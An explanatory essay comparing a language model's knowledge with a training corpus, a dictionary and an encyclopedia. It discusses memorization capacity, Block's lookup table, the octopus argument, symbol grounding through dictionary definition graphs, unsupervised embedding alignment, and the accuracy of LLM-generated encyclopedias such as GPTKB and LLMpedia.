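# What a large language model knows, compared with a corpus, a dictionary or an encyclopedia

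## What a corpus, a reference work and a language model each contain

A large language model is a neural network that computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is. Developers train it on a very large body of human writing, after which it can answer questions about most things people have written about. Dictionaries and encyclopedias also hold information taken from human writing, and people consult them for many of the same purposes. Researchers in linguistics, philosophy, psychology and computer science disagree about whether the model has anything that these reference works lack. Some regard the model as a rearranged copy of its training text, and credit any understanding in its answers to the people who wrote that text or who read the output. Others argue that training on text produces internal representations of concepts, which the model can apply to new cases, carry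 across languages and connect to images.

### Stored text, arranged text and trained weights

A corpus is the text that developers train a model on. For its Llama 3 language models, Meta collected about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report, puts the mixture at roughly half general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, 17 per cent code and 8 per cent multilingual text. Such a collection is not arranged to help a person find the answer to a question.

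A reference work is text arranged for looking things up. Editors choose the contents, divide them into entries and put these in order, so that a reader can find the entry on zinc.

Unlike a corpus or a reference work, a language model stores no text except its vocabulary list. It consists of numbers called weights, or parameters, by which the network multiplies its inputs to produce an output. The smallest Llama 3 model has 8 billion of them. During training, software splits the corpus into tokens and feeds them to the model. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and the training procedure then slightly adjusts each weight in the direction that would have made the actual next token more probable. After trillions of tokens, developers usually train the model further with example instructions and human ratings to turn it from a text predictor into an assistant.

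The weights stay fixed once training ends, but the model's representations change with each input. A representation is the pattern of numbers inside the model that stands for a word, a sentence or an image while the model processes it. A concept representation stays much the same across different wordings of one idea and serves more than one task. Pavlick (2023), in *Symbols and grounding in large language models*, cites a small example, a set of parameters that encode statements about time whether the text gives a range of hours or a day with a closing time.

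Researchers examine a model's representations mainly with probes and interventions. A probe is a small model trained to read a chosen property from another model's representations. An intervention changes a representation to see whether the output changes as predicted. Researchers need interventions because a probe may pick up information that the model doesn't use to produce its answers. In one intervention that Pavlick describes, researchers changed a model's encoding of Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, and the model's predictions about his professional achievements changed to match.

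A book on a shelf answers no questions, and neither does a file of weights on a disk. Somebody has to open the one and a computer has to run the other. The fair comparison therefore sets a running model against a book plus a reader, or against a corpus plus a search procedure. It matters a good deal who the reader is. An educated adult brings a lifetime of concepts to an encyclopedia, and a good answer may owe more to the adult than to the page. A program that matches strings by fixed rules brings nothing of the kind, so its results give a better idea of what the text supplies by itself. The corpus baseline is a measure in this spirit: the result that word counts or static word vectors achieve on a test without the language model. (A static word vector is a fixed list of numbers for a word, computed from the other words that occur near it in the corpus.)

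### Whether the weights could hold the corpus

Arithmetic shows that models whose sizes have been published cannot simply be the corpus in another file format, contrary to the bluntest version of the sceptical view.

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured storage capacity by training small models on random strings of tokens. Such strings contain no pattern to learn, so a model can get better at predicting them only by storing them. As the researchers added more strings, the amount stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, an 8-billion-parameter model such as Llama 3 8B can hold 8 × 10⁹ × 3.6 = 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. It was trained on 15 trillion tokens, about 520 for each bit of capacity. At Llama 3's English average of 3.94 characters per token, that is about 59 terabytes of plain text,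 some 16,000 times what the model can store.

The size of plain text overstates how much information it contains, though, because text compresses well. In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) shrank a gigabyte of English Wikipedia to 32.3 per cent of its size with gzip, a common compression program, and to 8.9 per cent with the language model Llama 2 7B. Applying these rates to Llama 3's corpus gives the following sizes.

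| Item | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| Corpus as plain text | 59 TB |
| Corpus at gzip's rate | 19 TB |
| Corpus at Llama 2 7B's rate | 5.3 TB |
| 8 billion weights, all 16 bits of each counted | 16 GB |
| 8 billion weights at 3.6 bits each | 3.6 GB |

Even at the best rate, the corpus is about 1,500 times too large for the model to store. If every bit of every weight could be used for storage, it would still be about 330 times too large. The factor of 1,500 shrinks as models grow, and is about 30 for the largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens.

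Some of these figures are uncertain. Morris and colleagues tested models of at most 20 million parameters in this experiment, so the figure for 8 billion is an extrapolation by a factor of 400. It is also a lower bound, because training does not find the best possible weights. They give the size of the 15-trillion-token corpus as around 7 terabytes. That is less than half a byte per token, which is hard to reconcile with four characters a token, but even 7 terabytes would be nearly 2,000 times the model's capacity. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compares their estimate with an earlier one of about 2 bits per parameter, which Allen-Zhu and Li derived from invented facts, and takes 2 to 4 bits as the range. At any value in that range, the model's capacity is far too small to store the corpus.

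Carlini, Lee and colleagues showed in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) that models reproduce parts of their training text word for word. Models do this more often when they are larger, when the passage occurs more times in the corpus and when the prompt supplies more of the surrounding text. At Llama 2's rate, the gigabyte of Wikipedia in the compression experiment comes to 89 megabytes, a fortieth of 3.6 gigabytes, so a model might have room for a whole encyclopedia. But having the capacity does not mean that a model learns the facts in training. Lu and colleagues estimated in 2024 that memorising every fact in the database Wikidata would take around a trillion parameters and a hundred passes through the data.

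A model can reproduce a string without having stored it. A model that prints the value of 2¹⁰⁰ may have memorised the digits or worked them out. When Morris and colleagues trained models on enough real text, with duplicates removed, the models could complete passages from the training set hardly more often than passages that were not in it. In the same experiments, once the models' capacity was full, they memorised less of individual passages and instead learned patterns that also helped on new text.

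Compression alone does not show that a model has found the concepts behind the text. Prediction and compression are the same task. If a model gives the next token a probability *p*, a suitable code can record that token in −log₂ *p* bits, which is one bit for a probability of a half and ten bits for a probability of 1 in 1,024. Training a model to predict its corpus therefore trains it to compress the corpus. Delétang and colleagues also used the equivalence in reverse to generate text with gzip, treating a continuation as more probable the fewer bits it adds to the compressed file. Gzip replaces repeated strings with references to earlier copies, and nobody credits it with a concept of anything it compresses. A language model evidently finds regularities that gzip misses, but the compression percentages do not show what kind they are. The percentages also leave out the size of the model.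 When Delétang and colleagues counted the weights, Llama 2's version of the one-gigabyte file took up 14 gigabytes.

### Block's lookup table

Good answers are no better as evidence than good compression, according to an argument that predates language models. Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) argues against the idea that intelligence is just the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever one hears. Block imagined programmers who write down every possible typed conversation of up to an hour in which one party's contributions are all sensible. A simple machine stores the list. When a person types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one and prints the next line. When the person replies, the machine looks for conversations that begin with those three lines, and so on. It can respond sensibly throughout any hour-long conversation, but Block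 says it has "the intelligence of a toaster" and credits any wit it displays to the programmers. He compares it to a man who seems to be a chess genius because he plays two grandmasters at once, when he is only relaying each one's moves to the other.

Nobody could build the machine. Block started from an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical twenty-word sentences. He assumed that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, a figure he admits is arbitrary, and calculated that there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations of a hundred sentences. He did not think this mattered, because he was refuting a definition, which only requires the machine to be logically possible.

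A table that stored a continuation for every possible sequence would be too large for an actual language model to contain. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000²⁰, or roughly 10⁹⁴, sequences of 20 tokens, and the table would need an entry for each. Physicists put the number of atoms in the observable universe at about 10⁸⁰. Newer vocabularies are larger. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) lists 128,256 tokens for Llama 3 and 200,019 for OpenAI's GPT-4o, which raise the total to about 10¹⁰² and 10¹⁰⁶. Most of these sequences are gibberish, but even the sensible ones are too many for a corpus to cover. Fifteen trillion tokens, cut into sentences of twenty words, would cover fewer than one in a thousand of Block's 10¹⁵ sensible sentences. A model that continues an arbitrary sensible sentence is therefore computing the continuation,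 since in most cases it has none stored.

A language model's computation may still be shallow. Block pointed out that a smaller machine might combine a modest store of conversations with tricks like those in ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 program, which looked for a keyword such as "father" and returned a stock question about fathers. A language model that relied on partial matches with its corpus and a large number of such tricks would easily fit in 3.6 gigabytes. This makes it a much better sceptical hypothesis to test than the idea that the model is a lookup table.

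Philosophers have also contested Block's verdict on the table. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, objects that the verdict directs attention to the trivial search routine and away from the table. An automatic process could produce such a table by optimising a program that models a human mind, and he argues that one should then grant the table whatever mental states one would grant the program. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, another reply, holds that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner workings, shows its lack of intelligence. The comparison with books needs only the weaker point that very different processes can produce a right answer, and neither objection undermines that point. To tell these processes apart, an experimenter has to look inside the system or choose questions on which stored answers are of no use.

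### The octopus and the postage stamp

Some critics hold that a system trained on text alone could never acquire meanings. Bender and Koller (2020) made the best-known case for this in *Climbing towards NLU*. They define form as any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (*e*, *i*) in which *e* is an expression and *i* is the communicative intent that a speaker can use *e* to convey. Understanding is recovering *i* from *e*. Intents concern something outside language, such as a window that somebody wants opened or a person's date of birth. A corpus contains expressions but not intents, so on this account a model trained on it has nothing from which to learn the relation.

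In their often-cited illustration, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and exchange messages by telegraph through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is very good at statistics and in time predicts B's replies to A with great accuracy. One day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place, and it handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus, which has never seen a coconut or a rope, can only repeat a phrase that B used on similar occasions, such as "Cool idea, great job!" Then a bear attacks A, who has a couple of sticks and begs for advice on making a weapon, and the octopus cannot give any useful advice.

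Bender and Koller report in a footnote that they gave the bear emergency to GPT-2, a 2019 language model, which answered "You're not going to get away with this!" This part of the story is out of date, because a current model will give sensible advice about sticks and bears when asked. In *The Singleton Fallacy*, Sahlgren and Carlsson (2021) had already asked what would happen if the octopus also tapped the transatlantic cable and read twenty years of web traffic, and they saw no reason why it would not then write something useful. More reading would not change the story's other claim, that the octopus could not pick a coconut out of a row of objects. The octopus lacks grounding, a connection between a symbol and the thing it stands for that does not depend only on other symbols.

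Lake and Murphy (2020), in *Word meaning in minds and machines*, reach a similar verdict from psychology. On the view they defend, a word is a pointer to a concept, and the concept links the word to the world through perception and action. Somebody who hears "Watch out for the car!" draws on knowledge of what cars look like, where they drive and why they are dangerous, and steps back onto the pavement. Lake and Murphy granted that the language systems of the time modelled human judgements of word similarity fairly well. Their complaint was that the systems depended too much on patterns in text and had too little connection with the goals and beliefs that people use words to express. They listed five things that word meanings must support:

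- describing a scene in view, or understanding such a description;
- choosing words to suit one's own desires and plans;
- responding properly to instructions;
- making and grasping new combinations, such as "apartment dog" or "apple train";
- changing one's beliefs on being told something, for instance that dolphins are mammals.

A text-only language model, trained without images, sound or action, cannot attempt the first of these when the scene is presented as an image. Experimenters can compare such a model directly with people on new combinations and changes of belief, because these require only words.

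Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, deny that meaning depends on reference in the way the octopus story assumes. People understand "justice", which has no visible referent, and "perpetual motion machine", which cannot have one. Even a postage stamp doesn't need a particular physical form. A country could issue stamps made of clear glass, stamps larger than a house, or stamps that exist only as online records, and anyone who knows the word would accept them. They would share the role of something people pay for and attach to a letter so that somebody will deliver it. The meaning of the word lies largely in its relations to payment, letters and delivery, and changes when they change. Once credit cards had become a form of payment, people knew without being told that they could buy stamps with one. Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one optional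 part of such a role. The octopus is missing some parts of the role of "coconut", as people who had never heard of H₂O were missing part of the role of "water", but both may have much of the rest.

A model could learn these roles from text because people with concepts wrote it. Piantadosi and Hill compare this to working out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements, which carry information about gravity because gravity caused them. This makes it plausible that a model can recover some conceptual structure from a corpus, but it doesn't establish how much a given model recovers. They treat that as an empirical question and consider the early answers promising. However, several of the successes they cite, such as answering factual questions and extending stories, are of the kind that Block's argument gives reason to discount.

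This disagreement is partly about how to define meaning. If meaning is a relation between language and intents or objects outside it, a text-only model starts without one side of that relation, but if meaning is mostly a matter of conceptual role, the model may have much of it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes another position, which accepts the importance of reference but disputes Bender and Koller's conclusion. People can refer to the Andromeda galaxy without having perceived it because their community has a history of using the name, and Mandelkern and Linzen argued in 2024 that models trained on that community's writing may inherit reference in much the same way. When Michael and colleagues surveyed researchers in natural language processing in 2022, about half agreed that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

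Experiments can settle whether the relations among a model's internal states are there, but not which definition to prefer. The models' defenders ask for the same evidence of these relations as Block would. Piantadosi and Hill say that only the relations among a system's internal states determine what it means by a word, not its training data or architecture. Pavlick adds that both sides need this evidence, since someone who has not examined the representations has no basis for saying they are unlike ours.

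### Three questions for any comparison

Any experiment that compares a language model with a book or a corpus has to report how the corpus baseline scored on the same test. Bender and Koller give an example of what happens without that baseline. BERT, a language model from 2018, did surprisingly well on a test of understanding arguments because it could pick the right answers from cue words alone. When Niven and Kao added altered examples that balanced those words between right and wrong answers, its score fell to chance.

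Once the baseline is known, the next step is to compare the model's score with it. If word counts can match a high score, that score is evidence about the corpus. A further test is whether what the model learned from words fits things it never received as language, such as the arrangement of colours or the contents of a picture. Success on that test bears most directly on the case of the octopus, which has the messages but no access to the island.

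Evidence about what text alone can teach has to come from models trained only on text. Developers now train many models on images as well, and if such a model knows that crimson is closer to scarlet than to teal, it may have learned this from the images. The language model in Llama 3 is text-only, because Meta trained it on text and later added images through a separate component, without changing the language model's weights. Even so, its corpus was full of sentences by people who could see. When Meta's engineers cleaned the web pages, they kept the short descriptions that authors attach to images, because on many pages these spell out mathematics that the page shows only as a picture.

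## A dictionary: definitions that lead only to other words

Someone trying to learn a language from a dictionary written entirely in that language is not much better off than the octopus on the telegraph cable, which had only messages to learn from. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad used such a dictionary to explain what he named the symbol grounding problem, the question of how symbols can mean anything to a system that has only other symbols to explain them. Suppose a person who knows no Chinese tries to learn it from a dictionary written only in Chinese. She looks up a word and finds a definition she cannot read. However long she keeps looking up the words in each definition, she finds only more Chinese words.

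Harnad acknowledged that codebreakers have deciphered ancient scripts from material almost as unpromising. He thought they could do this because they already knew a language and the sort of world the texts described. A machine that has only symbols is worse off, like someone who has to learn Chinese as a first language from the dictionary.

### Circles of definitions

Harnad and several colleagues later turned the story into a question with a numerical answer: how few words must a reader already know in order to learn all the others from their definitions? Blondin Massé, Chicoisne and colleagues (2008), in *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?*, treat a dictionary as a directed graph, a set of points joined by arrows. Each word is a point, and an arrow runs to it from every word in its definition. Every word that appears in a definition must have an entry of its own. A reader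 who knows a set of words *U* can learn any word whose defining words all belong to *U*, so one round of study enlarges the set to

R(*U*) = *U* ∪ {*v* : every word in the definition of *v* is in *U*}.

The reader repeats this until a round adds nothing new. If the result is the whole dictionary, *U* is a grounding set.

An invented dictionary of eight words shows how this works. Grammatical words such as "not" and "of" do not count.

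| Word | Definition |
|---|---|
| male | not female |
| female | not male |
| parent | someone with a child |
| child | someone with a parent |
| mother | female parent |
| son | male child |
| grandmother | mother of a parent |
| grandson | son of a child |

No definition uses "grandmother" or "grandson", so a reader can learn the other words without them. Once they are deleted, no remaining definition uses "mother" or "son", so these can be deleted too. The deletions stop there, because each of the four remaining words, "male", "female", "parent" and "child", helps to define another. The words left after all such deletions form the dictionary's Kernel.

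A reader doesn't need to know the whole Kernel. Somebody who knows only "female" and "child" can learn "male" and "parent" in the first round, "mother" and "son" in the second, and "grandmother" and "grandson" in the third. One word would not be enough, because "male" and "female" define each other, as do "parent" and "child", and a reader must already know one word in each circle to learn the other. The smallest grounding sets therefore contain one word from each circle, which gives four possible sets. A reader who knew only "male" and "female" could learn no other words from them.

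The same holds for any dictionary. Blondin Massé and colleagues prove that a set of words is a grounding set exactly when it contains at least one word from every circle of definitions. If a reader knows no word in a circle, they can't learn any of its words from the dictionary, because each is defined using another word in the circle. If the reader knows a word in every circle, at least one unknown word must have a definition made up entirely of known words. The reader can learn that word, then repeat the step until no unknown words are left.

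Every complete dictionary contains circular definitions. A reader who looks up a word, then a word in its definition, and so on, must eventually return to a word already looked up, because the dictionary is finite and every word has an entry. Harnad's reader, who starts with no words, therefore can't learn any from a dictionary, however good it is.

### Four English dictionaries

*The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* (Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues, 2014) applied the method to real dictionaries. The Cambridge and Longman dictionaries are for learners of English, and WordNet is a large lexical database. The percentages in the table are calculated from the paper's counts.

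| Dictionary | Words | Kernel | Smallest grounding set | Share of dictionary | Share of Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 25,132 | 2,241 | 373 | 1.5% | 17% |
| Longman | 31,026 | 2,326 | 452 | 1.5% | 19% |
| Merriam-Webster | 91,388 | 10,955 | 1,396 | 1.5% | 13% |
| WordNet | 85,195 | 9,802 | 1,094 | 1.3% | 11% |

Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues put the smallest set at about 1 per cent of a dictionary and, on average, 15 per cent of the Kernel. The publishers of the two learners' dictionaries meant to write every definition from a list of about 2,000 common words, though they did not keep to it strictly. Fewer than a quarter as many words would have been enough. Nobody knows a fast general method for finding the smallest set, and for the two larger dictionaries several days of computing found only sets close to the minimum. Each dictionary has a vast number of smallest sets,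 so no single one is the list of basic English words.

Some of these words name things that a parent can point at, but at least half of each set comes from the Core, a tightly interlinked part of the Kernel. Core words are on average no more concrete than words in the rest of the dictionary, though people learn them younger and use them more often.

The counts depend on drastic simplifications. The researchers kept only the first meaning of each word and treated a definition as an unordered collection of words, so "mother of a parent" and "parent of a mother" would be the same definition. Goulet, Blondin Massé and Abdenbi (2025), in *Approaching the Source of Symbol Grounding with Confluent Reductions*, tried to improve on this with eight dictionaries by having a program translate each definition into a diagram of its meaning. This produced larger Kernels, but the program also lost more of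 the definitions, often because it gave different words the same label. Better methods may therefore change the exact percentages, but the proof that a reader needs some words to begin with does not depend on them.

The counts also don't describe how anybody learns a language. Lexicographers write for adults, and Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues expect that people mix experience with verbal explanation throughout their lives. Harnad (2025) adds in *Language writ large* that much of the learning comes before names. A castaway on an island where mushrooms are the only food has to find out by trial and error which kinds are poisonous, whether or not she has words for them. Someone who already knows can tell her which features to look for, but only if she knows what the words for those features refer to.

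Only about 1 per cent of the words in a dictionary need a connection to something outside it. The rest could in principle get their meaning through definitions alone, that is, from their relations to other words. This is encouraging for defenders of text-only models, but such a model does not have the 1 per cent to start from, unless it can get those words in some way that a dictionary does not allow.

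### What a corpus adds

A dictionary usually defines a word in a sentence or two, while a large corpus may contain it in millions of sentences by people who were not trying to define it. A dictionary entry for "lemon" describes a sour yellow fruit. In a corpus, people also write that lemon juice curdles milk and stings in a cut, that frost damages the trees, and that a disappointing car is a lemon. Many of these writers had handled lemons, and what they mentioned depended partly on what lemons do.

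Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) deny in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* that language models have any grounding, but they agree that a corpus carries this kind of information. Because people use words systematically to talk about a world they share, words for causally related things tend to occur together, and patterns of use reflect how things are categorized and what follows from what. A model can exploit these patterns even though no single sentence states them. The proof about circles in dictionary graphs assumes that a reader can learn a word only from its definition, so it does not show how much someone could infer from a million examples of the word's use, although those examples also consist of words.

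Harnad considers this last fact decisive. He wrote his article as a dialogue with GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, and told it, "You lack grounding, just as a dictionary does." In his view, a dictionary's words get their meaning from the lexicographers' experience, and a model's words get theirs from the experience of the people who wrote its corpus. A reader can learn a new category from either one because the defining words already mean something to the reader. Harnad does not think the model can learn this way, because learning from a description requires already knowing its words, and the learner must first have connected some words to things through the senses.

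Harnad calls a large language model a "super-dictionary" because, in practice, it can extend a description for as long as the reader likes and deal with each confusion as it comes up, while a dictionary gives only a short, approximate definition. He bets that the model's smallest grounding set would be about the size of an ordinary dictionary's if it covered the same vocabulary.

He also admits that he did not expect models to do so well, and that nobody can fully explain why they do. His hunches, as he calls them, are that language at this scale has built-in constraints that steer a model towards sensible output. One constraint may be that the whole body of what people say, together with what they never say, has a shape that resembles the world, even though the word "cat" does not look like a cat and "The cat is on the mat" does not look like a cat on a mat. A model might detect that shape,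 while no person could take in enough text to do so. The model would then pick up the limits on what people say about the world much as it picks up grammar, without anybody stating the rules.

Harnad takes another suggestion from colour perception. Two greens look more alike than a green and a blue that are just as far apart in wavelength. People who learn to sort things into difficult categories show a weaker version of this effect, and so do neural networks. After training, a network's representations of items in the same category are closer together, and those of items in different categories are further apart. Harnad wonders whether this also happens in a language model that has learned its categories from descriptions, and whether it partly makes up for the model's lack of senses. Other things he suggests might help make up for this lack are the dependence of verbal learning on direct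 experience, the circularity of definitions, the close link between producing and understanding language, and perhaps a conjecture of Noam Chomsky's about the laws of thought.

He offers no experiments for any of this. But if the resemblance hypothesis is right, it gives the other side considerable support, because a model that had picked up a pattern resembling the structure of the world would have something no dictionary provides, whether or not we call it grounding. Experimenters could look for that pattern inside the model.

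### Borrowed grounding

Floridi and colleagues develop Harnad's comparison into an argument that language models get around the symbol grounding problem without solving it. They set out two routes from a question to a claim about the world. On the first, a person consults texts and interprets them. On the second, the person types a prompt, a model produces a string of tokens, and the person interprets that. In a situation *h*, the first route leads to a set of propositions *P*<sub>human</sub>(*h*), which an ideally well-informed reader could draw from reliable texts, and the second leads to a set *P*<sub>AI</sub>(*h*). The model is reliable in that situation if

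*P*<sub>AI</sub>(*h*) ⊆ *P*<sub>human</sub>(*h*),

that is, if it adds nothing that the reader could not have got from the texts. Any extra proposition counts as a hallucination. Their examples include Air Canada's chatbot, which told a customer about a refund policy that did not exist.

Their diagram also has an arrow for experience, which runs directly from the person to the world. The model has no such arrow. People who write that snow is white have usually seen snow, and other people can hold them to what they say. On this account, the model learns only that people write the sentence in certain contexts, and even interpreting its output as a proposition about snow is left to the reader. The model's success is real, but it depends on connections made by the people who wrote the corpus.

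Floridi and colleagues apply the same reasoning to evidence that might seem to count against them. If researchers find a state inside a model that tracks some feature of the world, as others have argued they might, Floridi and colleagues reply that the tracking is second-hand, because the model derived it from human text. They say much the same about Piantadosi and Hill's conceptual roles. The model may well reproduce the relations among human concepts, but in people these relations rest on experience and social practice. They argue that adding a camera does not help either, since a digital image is another representation that people produced.

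This is hard to dispute up to a point, since a text-only model got everything it has from text, and people wrote nearly all of that text. It is less clear whether this disqualifies the model. People also depend on others for what they have never perceived, such as the Andromeda galaxy, and Floridi and colleagues accept this for somebody who knows Paris only from documents. They distinguish that reader from a model because the reader has directly experienced other things, such as streets and buildings, that help make sense of the documents. The disagreement is therefore about whether the chain must end in the learner's own experience or may end in somebody else's.

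The argument also doesn't settle how much of the model's structure is borrowed. A dictionary and a model both depend on their authors, yet Floridi and colleagues accept that the model has extracted regularities from its text that the authors never wrote down. Their measure of reliability is of little help here, because it covers only whether the designated texts support a claim. When a customer-service chatbot at the payments company Klarna answered a Python question with correct code, they counted the answer as a failure because the company's help pages did not cover programming.

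### Could the words mean something else entirely?

In *Large Language Models Understanding*, Nissani (2025) makes the more radical argument that no amount of borrowed structure could give a model's words a definite meaning. He represents a language as a one-to-one mapping between concepts and words, leaving out complications such as synonyms. Speakers learn the concepts, the words and the mapping, whereas a language model receives the words and learns only how probable each one is in a given context.

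A community of humans and a community of intelligent ants might live in worlds so different that they share no concepts. They could still have the same number of concepts and, however unlikely, the probability of each word in each context could be practically the same in both languages. Because spelling is arbitrary, the ants could even spell their words like ours. A model trained on human writing would then learn the same probabilities as one trained on ant writing, and nothing it learned would determine whether a given word stands for the human concept or the ant one. A person and an ant who read its output would both find it perfectly sensible but would take it to be about different things.

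The eight-word dictionary has a small version of this problem. If we swap "male" with "female", "parent" with "child", "mother" with "son" and "grandmother" with "grandson" throughout, the entry "mother: female parent" becomes "son: male child", which was already in the dictionary. The same happens with every other entry, so we end up with the same dictionary in a different order. Someone who knew all about families but none of these words could not tell from the definitions which word meant "mother" and which meant "son".

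Adding one more entry, "daughter: female child", removes the ambiguity. The exchange would turn it into an entry for a male parent, which the dictionary doesn't have. Of the 362,880 ways to pair the nine words with nine meanings, only one keeps every definition correct. A perfectly regular network can fit its subject in several ways, but a few irregularities may leave only one. The relations among tens of thousands of English words are very irregular, so defenders of language models can reply that these relations probably fit the world in only one way.

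The reply does not refute Nissani's argument, which requires only that the two languages could coincide, "no matter how small the probability might be". Making the network more complicated makes the coincidence less likely but not impossible. The reply does weaken his conclusion that the words of a language model are "totally detached from their concepts", because an improbable world of ants is a poor reason to think that a corpus contains no usable information about what its words refer to in our world. Nissani also says that language models evidently lack a set of internal concept representations, but he reports no measurement of any model.

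The reply is incomplete, because the stranger could identify "daughter" only by matching the words against what she already knew about families. The codebreakers were in the same position. A text-only model has only the words, so even if the network of words fits the world in a single way, something else must supply what the words are matched against.

### Matching without paired examples

An image model represents each picture as a vector, or embedding, which is a list of numbers. Similar pictures get similar vectors. If images of cats lie closer to images of dogs than to images of trucks, and the words "cat", "dog" and "truck" are arranged in the same way, a program might be able to match the words to the images without any labelled examples.

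Schnaus and colleagues tried this in 2025. They represented each category by the vectors of its images and, separately, by the vector of its name. They then searched for the pairing of images with names that made the distances among the images best match the distances among the names. Ten categories have 3,628,800 possible pairings, and a random one gets one category right on average. For many small sets of categories, the search found pairings much better than chance. They also used this method to build an image classifier without any labelled images, and it did better than guessing.

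This is direct evidence against the idea that relations among words carry no information about which word goes with which thing, but it comes from very small problems. The number of pairings grows so fast that an exact search soon becomes impractical, and from the larger image collections the researchers selected groups of categories that looked likely to match. A language's vocabulary is far larger than ten categories chosen this way, and most words do not name anything that can be photographed.

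Also in 2025, Jha and colleagues worked with far more items, but both sets of vectors came from text models. Different text models give the same sentence different vectors. The researchers trained a network to translate one model's vectors into another's without showing it two vectors for the same text. They trained it to produce translations that a second network could not distinguish from genuine vectors, and to return the original when a vector was translated there and back. For the best pairs of models, the translations reached a cosine similarity of up to 0.92 with the correct vectors, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. In the best case, the translations were enough to match every one of more than 8,000 shuffled texts correctly.

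So an arrangement of thousands of items can be irregular enough to determine the pairing. But both models had learned from human writing, so their agreement is much less surprising than agreement between words and photographs, and it doesn't connect either model to anything outside text. In 2017 Conneau and colleagues had already aligned the static word vectors of two languages by a similar method, without a bilingual dictionary, so simple statistics about which words occur together in a corpus contain some of the structure that makes such matching possible.

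## An encyclopedia written out of a model's weights

A language model can state many facts, and researchers can check these against a reference work. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, a 2019 paper by Petroni and colleagues, began this line of research. A knowledge base is a database of facts, usually stored as triples of a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Nelson Mandela, award, Nobel Peace Prize". Petroni and colleagues gave models sentences with a gap, such as "Dante was born in ___", and counted how often the models filled it correctly.

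A test like this covers only the facts an experimenter thought to ask about. Encyclopedia editors must also decide which subjects deserve an entry and what belongs in each one. To compare a model's work with theirs, researchers have since had models produce whole reference works, including the list of entries.

### From one entry to a million

*Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes GPTKB, a knowledge base built entirely from the output of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The program started with one subject, the American engineer Vannevar Bush, and prompted the model to state everything it could about him as triples of subject, relation and object. Two of the triples gave his affiliation as MIT and his birthplace as Everett, Massachusetts. The program then prompted the model to identify which objects were named things,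 because early attempts without this filter had drifted into translations and loose phrases. MIT and Everett passed the filter, so the program repeated both steps with each of them as the subject.

After ten rounds, the program had asked about 5.8 million names and received 101 million triples about 2.9 million of them. The run took 27 hours, and the project cost $3,500. The output then needed a lot of cleaning up, because the model had answered each prompt separately without keeping its terms consistent. It had used 788,000 names for relations, including both "isA" and "instanceOf" for the same one, and had made separate entries for John F. Kennedy and John Fitzgerald Kennedy. In *GPTKB v1.5*, Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) later spent $14,000 on a knowledge base of similar size from a larger model, GPT-4.1.

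Hu and colleagues checked a sample of triples from the first version by searching the web and having another language model judge them from the search results alone. It rated 31 per cent of the triples true, 61 per cent plausible, 1 per cent implausible and 7 per cent false. Some entries were about subjects GPT-4o-mini had made up. With fictional characters, it tended to continue a series by changing the number, which produced names such as Agent 71 and Agent 72.

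The prompt used to build GPTKB suggested "5 or 10" facts for obscure subjects and 50 to 100 for famous ones. About 860,000 subjects have exactly 10 triples and 66,000 have exactly 50, and most others are close to one of these values. The size of GPTKB therefore partly reflects the wording of the prompt and isn't a count of the facts in the model.

*LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026) extended the method to full articles. For each subject, the model proposes section headings and then writes an article under them, marking the terms that should link to other articles. A program merges different spellings of the same term. The model then rejects terms too general for their own entry, such as "engineer". Finally, the program compares the remaining terms with existing entries. When two are very similar, the model reads the opening words of both articles to decide whether they describe the same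 thing. It should merge "Deutschland" with "Germany" but keep apple the fruit separate from Apple the company. The surviving terms become new subjects. The model cannot search the web or consult a document at any stage.

OpenAI's GPT-5-mini started from Vannevar Bush again and wrote just over a million articles. The articles contained 70 million links, of which about 1.06 million led to new subjects. Saeed and Razniewski also used two models with publicly available weights, one from Meta and one from the Chinese company DeepSeek, to write about 120,000 articles each.

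### How good an encyclopedia it is

To check an article, Saeed and Razniewski had a smaller model extract up to ten factual claims from it. They searched for evidence using only the subject's name, so that the article could not influence what they found. The smaller model then marked each claim as supported, refuted or undecided by that evidence. They used Wikipedia if it had an article on the subject. Otherwise, they searched 133 selected sites, including government sites, academic publishers and other encyclopedias.

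| GPT-5-mini's articles | Evidence | Supported | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample, subjects on Wikipedia | Wikipedia | 68.4% | 1.2% | 30.5% |
| Random sample, subjects not on Wikipedia | Selected sites | 57.6% | 0.6% | 41.8% |
| One link from Vannevar Bush | Wikipedia | 94.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| Six links from Vannevar Bush | Wikipedia | 56.0% | 1.0% | 43.0% |
| Subjects of much-edited Wikipedia articles | Wikipedia | 86.0% | 0.8% | 13.3% |

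Wikipedia had articles on 56.7 per cent of the subjects in the random sample. The selected sites had usable evidence on 311 of the other 433, and the second row of the table covers only those 311.

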